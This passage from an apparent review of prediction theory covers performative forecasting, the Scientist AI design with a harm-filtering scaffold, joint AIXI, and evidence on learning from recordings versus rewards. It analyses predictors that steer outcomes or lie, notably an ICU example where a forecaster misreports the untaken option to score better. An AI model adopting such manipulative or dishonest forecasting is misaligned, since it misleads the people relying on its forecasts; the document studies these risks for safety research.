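Suppose the website first announces 0 and then repeatedly replaces its forecast with the frequency it observes. With enough data each time, the announcements are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on. The distance from 0.4 halves with every round.

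Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and its slope may change by at most β per unit of change in the model or the data. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the concert example ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance.

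The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. For example, if the true probability is 1 − p, then ε is 1, and a website that starts by forecasting 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. In the Covid example, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. The bank's retraining does converge, but the first forecast determines whether it ends at 0.3 or 0.9.

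Stable and optimal models are close together if the data are not very sensitive to the model's predictions and the loss function is sufficiently convex. Otherwise they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a unique stable point can even have the highest performative risk of any model. This happens if a forecast of p makes the concert's true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining converges to 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected error, with a minimum of 0.20 at forecasts of 0 and 1. A self-consistent forecast can be accurate and still score badly because the event has become hard to predict.

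### Having effects and choosing them

Two newspapers could both announce a 0.9 chance of a run for different reasons. The first has recorded runs after nine out of ten similar announcements. The second has compared the expected loss from announcing 0.9, which is 0.325, with the expected loss from announcing 0.3, which is 0.611, and picked the lower. Both forecasts affect the chance of a run, but only the second newspaper chooses its forecast for that effect. If both had started at 0.3, the first would observe runs three times out of ten and stay at 0.3, while the second would switch to 0.9.

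Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the first kind of training, which holds outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast. The self-consistent forecast the predictor reaches then depends on its starting point, not on any preference for predictable events.

Selection can also arise without a forecaster who plans it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways this can happen. A model may have learned to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or it may have learned from historical data and then behave differently once its forecasts have effects. Competition between models can also select forecasts. If one newspaper always announces 0.3 and another, in a different town, always announces 0.9, a publisher who keeps the one with the lower loss selects the forecast that causes runs, even if neither newspaper compares forecasts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced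 Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that changing the training procedure can in this way reveal a previously hidden incentive.

### Does a fixed record keep a predictor passive?

One proposal is to train only on events that have already happened. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a forum post, calls this "postdiction". For example, the language model GPT-3 learned to guess the next word in texts that people had usually written years earlier. Its guesses could not change those texts, so training could not reward it for influencing them. This restores Solomonoff's passive setting during training.

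The same post describes how the protection can fail. Suppose traders secretly read a model's expectations about share prices. They buy when it expects a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it expects a fall. The model's expectations of a rise then tend to come true, while its expectations of a fall often fail, so ordinary error correction gradually trains it never to expect a fall. The model learned only from prices that were already fixed, but its earlier outputs had helped to set them. The post suggests either not acting on the model's expectations or telling the model when somebody does.

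*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a design called Scientist AI. Its predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed collection of data. The data record most texts as claims, such as "the newspaper wrote that the bank is safe", rather than as facts. This is meant to make the predictor explain the goals of human writers instead of imitating them. The design also requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no effect of a released forecast may influence which predictor the training produces. Developers may not even choose between two versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release.

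A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It asks the predictor how likely each output is to cause harm, and withholds those above a threshold. The safety argument then has four steps:

1. The harms in question require many coordinated errors, because the predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again for the outputs to pass.
2. Among all predictors with a similar training loss, only a small fraction make such a pattern of errors before training has favoured any of them. Let R be the largest such fraction at any level of loss.
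3. Training gets no signal about consequences, so it can raise this fraction only through accidental correlations, by a factor of at most C.
4. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion. The theorem does not give a value for R or C. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but they specify requirements for a system rather than a finished system in which R and C could be measured.

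The main objection, which concerns the third step, is that a fixed record removes the reward for influence but doesn't determine what the predictor will do in situations unlike the record. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that if all we know about a model is that it was trained on prediction, it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. The model must also be myopic, making each forecast as accurate as possible instead of choosing early forecasts that make later ones easier. The paper still describes prediction as the easiest goal to train into a model, because it is so simple. Bengio and colleagues reply that a model secretly pursuing a harmful goal would still need the rare pattern of coordinated errors, but the strength of this reply depends on how good the estimates of R and C are.

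Repeated training is also a problem because Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to include observations of what earlier forecasts caused. Each run learns from a fixed record, but the series of runs resembles retraining at the bank, where the first forecast determines the last. Competition between companies could also favour predictors that make events predictable, even if every company followed the rules for its own training.

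Bengio and colleagues treat the release of a performative forecast as an intervention, much as Hutter treats actions. The predictor computes the probability of a bank run for each possible announcement, so its task always has a definite answer. The scaffold then picks an announcement by explicit rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, it could choose 0.3 because a run is harmful. If no forecast is self-consistent, it can choose the one that comes closest.

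This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to make it, and doing so is an action. The proof does not show that more ambitious scaffolds that pursue goals are safe, and it does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and controls around it. The case for the design is strong on the point that fixed data do not directly reward a predictor for influencing the world. It is weaker as a prediction of how a trained system will behave once people rely on it.

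### A forecast for each decision

Often a forecast matters only because somebody bases a decision on it. The forecaster can then state what will happen under each possible decision. In the Covid example, the forecasts "no wave of infections with distancing" and "a wave without it" are both correct, whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. If many people also stay at home because they read the forecast, the outcome still depends on what the forecaster announced.

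Conditional forecasts make a correct answer possible, but they don't necessarily make it the best-scoring one. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is self-consistent, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70%, which just fails to trigger the care. If the unit instead asks for two forecasts and chooses the option with the lower forecast risk, the forecaster can do better by lying:

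| Forecast risk of death | Extra care? | True risk | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single forecast of 70% | No | 90% | 0.441 |
| Honest pair: 90% without care, 20% with it | Yes | 20% | 0.500 |
| Dishonest pair: 90% without care, 95% with it | No | 90% | 0.325 |

The dishonest forecaster is accurate about the option that the unit takes and lies about the other, so no outcome ever contradicts the lie. This is the same problem as with off-path forecasts, except that the forecaster now gains from the error. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies by a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

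Each known remedy drops one of those conditions. The unit could choose at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested, but it would then have to deny care to some patients who need it. It could instead pay the forecaster according to how well patients do, but the unit would then have to state exactly what it values.

Hudson's own solution is to use two forecasters and score each by how much better it does than the other. Steering the decision towards a predictable outcome then helps both equally, so it improves neither one's score. Suppose both claim that care raises the risk to 95%. If one instead honestly forecasts 20%, and the unit acts on the most favourable forecast for each option, the patient gets care. The honest forecaster then has an expected log loss of 0.500, against 2.407 for the other, so it scores better. The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true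 probabilities. In a simple simulated environment, training on this score made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

### Predictors that include themselves in the sequence

One could apply Solomonoff's M to the whole history, including the agent's actions, as if one source had produced everything, whereas Hutter's ξ takes the actions as given. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI is an attempt to describe an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

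Dominance can fail here too. Because the agent plans with M, its actions can be harder to compute than any source on M's list, and the history then comes from a source that is not on the list. The agent also treats its own actions as evidence about which source is generating the history.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with a keypad that displays each key the agent presses. This environment has a very short program, so ξ always gives the correct series of displayed digits at least a fixed positive probability. But for some series of key presses, the probability joint AIXI's mixture gives the correct digits falls towards zero. The proof reuses the doubled bits on which Lattimore and colleagues showed that M can fail. Normalising M helps here too, because the probability of the correct next input then tends to one in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does.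 Whether this extends to environments with chance is still an open problem, as it is for the result of Lattimore and colleagues.

The failure is a worst case, because the proof uses key presses chosen to cause it. Joint AIXI might never produce those key presses, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in ordinary environments.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) restore the missing assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents use a mixture of "universes", each of which describes the agent together with everything around it. If the true universe is in the mixture, forecasts of the agent's own actions converge just as forecasts of its inputs do. Like Kim and Lee, they satisfy this same grain-of-truth assumption by giving the programs access to a reflective oracle.

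The Covid example shows how such an oracle avoids contradiction. Suppose the officials ask it whether the probability of many infections is above 1/2, and impose distancing if it answers yes. Any definite answer would then be false. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the officials impose distancing half the time, and the probability of many infections is exactly 1/2, so neither answer is wrong. In the bank example, one oracle could answer without contradiction that a run is likely, and another that it is unlikely. Using such an oracle guarantees a self-consistent forecast, but which forecast comes true depends on the choice of oracle.

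An agent that predicts itself can also learn about others from its own choices. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of two copies of the same AI playing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so an agent following causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, defects. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy to choose the same, so it cooperates and gets 3 instead of 1.

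If the two agents are similar but not identical, and each agent's choice has probability s of matching the other's, cooperating has an expected value of 3s and defecting 5 − 4s. By this reasoning, cooperation is better when s is above about 0.71. The agent is treating its own choice as evidence of the other's, and that evidence is only as reliable as the estimate of s. The imitator at the lock with the hidden label also treated its own action as evidence, but the code it entered was unrelated to the code on the label.

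## Whether learning from recorded data produces competence in action

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a huge collection of texts people have already written, a stage called pre-training. Many language models can also act, for example by using software. They may learn most of what acting requires by predicting what people write, or the ability may come mainly from a later stage, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives rewards. A model that has gone through both stages fits either explanation, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change one stage at a time.

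### Networks that approximate Solomonoff's predictor

No computer can calculate the universal distribution M, but a network can learn from samples that resemble it. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the output of random programs run on a universal machine. If 300 of the outputs start with 0110 and 240 of those continue with a 1, the network's log loss on that next symbol is lowest when it gives 1 a probability of 0.8. With more samples and longer-running programs, these proportions approach the predictions of normalised M, so a network with the lowest possible loss would make the same predictions. In the experiment, the programs ran for 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols.

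Each network trained on 64 million sequences. To judge the results without knowing M, Grau-Moya and colleagues compared each network's total log loss on a sequence with the length in bits of the program that had printed it, after removing superfluous instructions. M's loss cannot exceed this length. All the networks had losses below this limit, although their training data did not include the programs. But M's own loss can be well below the limit too. If 1,024 programs of the same length print the same sequence, M's loss is at least ten bits below that length, so beating the limit does not show that a network comes close to M.

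A stricter test used sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. For these, a known algorithm calculates the ideal Bayesian forecasts. After training on these sources, the largest transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type that reads one symbol at a time) matched the algorithm. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers did badly and the LSTMs did better, whereas Solomonoff's guarantee holds for sequences of any length. Transformers trained on random programs were also only slightly more accurate than chance on 15 other algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

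An informal experiment in June 2025 tested the reverse, whether models trained only on text could predict the output of random programs. On 10,000 binary outputs, GPT-2, an early family of language models, had a far lower log loss than simple statistical models fitted to other outputs of the same kind, and not much higher than that of a network trained specifically for the task. However, that network had received only about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues used, and larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better. The result is compatible with the idea that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but a model could also do this well by recognising repetition and a few other common patterns.

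In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the random programs with random networks. A string of random characters contains nothing to learn, but passing it through a network with random settings makes some characters and patterns recur. A transformer trained only on the resulting strings did better than chance at predicting each of six simple datasets it had never seen. On some, it beat a model that counts which characters tend to follow which. Larger transformers did better. After this preparation, training on real data also went faster and gave better results on new data.

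These experiments suggest that a network can learn to predict many kinds of sequence from examples unrelated to its later task, but none of the networks had to choose an action.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that some recordings show what causes what, contrary to the common objection that recordings show only which events occur together. A scientific paper, for example, describes interventions and their results, which provide evidence about causes even to someone who only reads about them.

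The first experiment used five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A network learned to imitate the expert by behaviour cloning, without acting itself. In every training episode, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

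In the test, the network had to act, and D was now the main influence on E. The network ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether any of four simpler rules could explain this, such as repeating the intervention after which the goal variable was largest, or relying on correlations. The network's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched those of any simpler rule. The network needed to experiment, because observing the variables in the test was not enough.

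In a variation with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The expert experimented only on those, and the network learned to do the same for combinations that had not occurred in training.

The network had learned a procedure for finding causal links. Suppose a film shows an expert opening thousands of locks, each with its own code. Each lock has a light that shows whether a digit is right, so the expert tests one digit at a time. An imitator can learn from the film how to find the next lock's code, even though the film doesn't contain that code. Unlike the owner with the hidden label, this expert starts without knowing the code, and the film records everything it learns. An imitator that sees the same results therefore has the same reasons for its next action.

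The same group tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. The model had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could discover when the third feature did so, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues had also selected the examples that worked best for the first two features, so the result shows what the model could do with good guidance rather than its usual performance.

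These experiments refute the claim that a passive learner can never acquire a method for finding causes, but they do not show that learning from recordings is as good as practice. The expert had already worked out the method, the networks had an unlimited supply of its demonstrations, and the causal systems were small. Lampinen and colleagues expect training with interaction to produce more robust strategies.

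### From acting to predicting

An agent that can reach many different goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it was trained. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this by extracting the predictions from the agent's choices.

Suppose a worn key on a keypad registers 70% of presses, and someone wants to learn this figure from an agent without seeing the key in use. For different values of k, they ask the agent to choose between two goals for the next 100 presses: "the key registers at most k times" and "the key registers more than k times". The agent's first action shows which goal it chose. A perfect agent chooses the second goal for every k up to 69 and the first from 70 onwards, so they can infer from the switch that the key registers a press with probability about 0.7.

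The theorem applies to agents that are good at goals made up of several steps. Let n be the largest number of steps for which the agent is competent, and let δ be its failure rate, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action leads to a certain result with probability p, the extracted estimate of p has an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

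For p = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the limit is 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit is still 0.1 for goals of 501 steps. Long-range competence therefore requires accurate predictions even when the agent often fails.

The proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, that the rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and shows that competence at a narrower range of goals is enough.

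Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that had learned from recordings of random actions in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Longer recordings made the agents competent at longer goals, and the average error of the extracted predictions fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error fell this way even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes they do not. Recorded data did produce competence in action in this experiment, but random actions in such a small environment eventually show what every action does in every state, which is not true of most recordings.

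Competence at single steps does not require a model. If one key registers 70% of presses and another 60%, an agent that only needs its next press to register will always choose the first. Its choice shows which key is better but not how good either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities.

### Why the theorem does not run backwards

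The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains a model, but a learner with a good model may still not act well. Someone who knows the rules of chess can predict the position after any move and still lose every game, because choosing good moves also requires planning. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned how its environment works and still act badly because of errors in planning. Their proof shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

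Even a perfect planner can fail if its model's off-path forecasts are wrong. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that planning makes this worse, because the planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, which include those the model overrates.

For example, suppose the recordings show only one button, which gives a reward of 0.5, while 100 other buttons each give 0.1. The model predicts the first button's reward perfectly, but for each of the others there is an independent 5% chance that it predicts 0.9. The chance that it overrates at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If it does, the planner chooses a bad button over the good one. A more powerful planner is more likely to find such an error because it can compare more options.

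Suwandi's main result for planning limits the damage. Let η be the model's excess log loss in bits per run, compared with an ideal mixture, on data from the policy that made the recordings. Choose a number c, and call a situation poorly covered if the new policy reaches it more than c times as often as the old one. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the new policy's value is wrong by at most

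chance of entering a poorly covered situation + √(c · η · ln 2 / 2)

With η = 0.001 and c = 10, the second term is about 0.06. If the new policy does things 1,000 times as often as they occurred in the recordings, c has to be 1,000 and the term is about 0.59, which makes the guarantee very weak. If the policy is certain to do something that never occurred in the recordings, the first term is 1 and there is no guarantee. Suwandi proves that both terms are necessary.

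This value is an average over the environments in the mixture, and it can be much worse for a single environment. An environment with a prior of 1/1,024 contributes little to the average loss, so a network with a low loss may still predict it badly. In the worst case, the factor of 1,024 is multiplied by the factor for rare actions. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it uses M exactly, whereas a trained network only approximates M.

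The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives some support to each side. It implies that even an agent that learns only from rewards must learn to predict in order to become generally competent. But it does not show that training on prediction is the best way to learn to predict, or that such training produces the other abilities that competence requires.

### The case for rewards from the start

*Position* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should learn to reason from rewards before they learn to predict human text. It compares current practice with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from human games and then improved through rewards. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, started from random play, used no human games and became stronger. Because the two programs also differed in other ways, Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board.

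An agent that learned only from rewards won every game against an agent that had only imitated the top 100 human players. It also played agents that had first imitated those players and then trained on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from what they had learned by imitation. It won 66% of its games against those with a weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.1) and 92% against those with a stronger one (0.5).

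The first result is good evidence that a learner trained on recordings of experts can perform well below what it could achieve through its own attempts. The other two are harder to interpret because the penalty alone can keep an agent from using what it has learned from its rewards. In a game of one move, an agent that maximizes its reward minus the penalty multiplies the odds of a move by e^(r/β), where r is the move's advantage in reward and β is the penalty's coefficient. Suppose human players find the better of two moves once in 1,000 games, and its reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the agent plays that move in only 0.7% of games, and with β = 0.1 in about 96%.

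Han and colleagues accept that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same policy. They defend the penalty as realistic, because a language model trained on rewards without one may start to produce gibberish that scores well. So the experiment supports a claim about a common training method more than a claim that recorded games do lasting damage. Go also suits learning by trial and error unusually well, since the rules are exact, the winner is clear and losing a game does no harm.

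For language, Han and colleagues used Qwen 1.5B, a small model already pre-trained in the ordinary way. The model had to pick, from four vectors of three numbers each, the one perpendicular to a given vector.

| Training after pre-training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Rewards only | 94% | 93% |
| Questions with answers, then rewards | 100% | 80% |

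Training the model on answers first made it worse on new questions than it had been at the start, and training it on rewards afterwards did not fix this. Han and colleagues observed that the model had learned to answer at once, so it no longer wrote out the intermediate steps that rewards could have improved. They say this agrees with earlier work by Chu and colleagues, who found that training on examples encouraged memorising, while training on rewards encouraged generalising.

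But all three versions began with pre-training on text, which had already brought the model to 89%, and rewards added four points. The recorded examples also contained only questions and answers, without the steps between them. Han and colleagues themselves expect a model to learn multiplication better from "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12" than from "3 × 4 = 12". A recording can include such steps, as it did in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, where explanations enabled the model to succeed. The Qwen experiment therefore shows that one poor kind of recording does harm, but not how well a model would do with recordings of complete solutions.

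### Finding something to reward

The best argument for learning from recorded data is that a reward can only reinforce what a learner already does now and then. A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words and parts of words, and Han and colleagues put the number of tokens at about 40,000. A model that picks tokens at random would produce one particular ten-token answer once in about 10^46 attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward. If pre-training has raised the probability of each correct token to one half, the model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, which is often enough for rewards to improve it.

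Recordings contain more information per step than rewards do. A reward for success or failure provides at most one bit per attempt, while a single token of text can provide up to about 15. Most of those bits may be irrelevant to the task, but the learner gets them without having to succeed first.

Han and colleagues recognise this problem and call reward-based training from scratch infeasible for natural language. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols and transferring the resulting ability to language later. As evidence that this could work, they note that models often learn language better after training on computer code. But that training usually consists of predicting code people have already written, so it supports starting with a structured, artificial language but doesn't support replacing prediction with rewards. Bloem's random networks also gave useful preparation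 through prediction alone.

### Choosing one's own data

The writer Gwern makes a broader case for action in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on whether people could avoid dangerous AI by building systems that only answer questions. He expects systems that act to be more useful and better at learning. Such a system can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each and which experiment to run next, rather than learning only from the data it is given.

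One of his examples is the design of experiments. Suppose a laboratory compares the average effects of two treatments on 100 patients, and results for the second treatment have nine times the standard deviation of results for the first. If each treatment gets 50 patients, the variance of the estimated difference is 1/50 + 81/50 = 1.64, in units of the first treatment's variance. With 10 and 90 patients, it is 1/10 + 81/90 = 1. An even split would need 164 patients to be as precise. A laboratory that adjusts the split as results arrive can get much of this benefit, but someone analysing a finished trial cannot change the split. Similarly, in the theory of query learning, choosing the questions can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

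Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that a system that can act is at least as good as one that only answers questions, because it can always choose not to act. This is true of the best policy available to each system, but not of what they learn in a given time. AIXI, for example, can behave like a pure predictor, but only after learning that its guesses don't affect the sequence. Gwern states a similar condition, that the system has enough data to learn when acting is useless. He does not mention in this argument that exploring may do permanent damage.

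The essay is less opposed to prediction than its title suggests. It describes reinforcement learning as "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. It also notes how well the language model GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only from text. Both remarks are consistent with a learner gaining knowledge through prediction, then correcting and extending it through its own attempts.

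### Systems with both kinds of training

Most of the progress of language models, which many people cite as evidence in this dispute, is consistent with both explanations. Han and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on simple programming tasks in two deliberately obscure languages. Average accuracy was 12% in one language and 29% in the other. In the first, OpenAI's o1, which had been trained extensively with rewards, did far better than the rest. However, o1 had also been pre-trained, and it may have differed from the other models in size and data. Its lead is a reason to suspect that rewards helped, but it doesn't show how much they would have achieved alone.

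One researcher who works on AIXI had been very sceptical that the methods behind text prediction would also solve reinforcement learning. Less than a year after publishing his view of language models, he wrote that it was not holding up well, because models that reason in writing had improved more than he expected. He still thought their greatest weakness was making long series of decisions, as in the video game Pokémon. In 2026 he also lost a bet on how quickly the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow. His revision is a fair response to the success of adding reward-based training to prediction, but it is not evidence for rewards over prediction, because the models that changed his mind had learned in both ways.

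The two sources may become even harder to tell apart in future systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if developers run out of good recorded data, models could train on data from their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. Records of one model's attempts would then be training data for another.

A cleaner experiment would compare two learners with the same network. One acts and improves through rewards, while the other never acts during training but receives the complete record of the first one's attempts, including the failures and rewards. If the second learner acts as well as the first, the benefit of interaction lies in the data it produces. If it does worse, a learner also needs to see the results of its own mistakes. The Go comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the imitator studied games by human players,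 not the games from which its opponent had learned.
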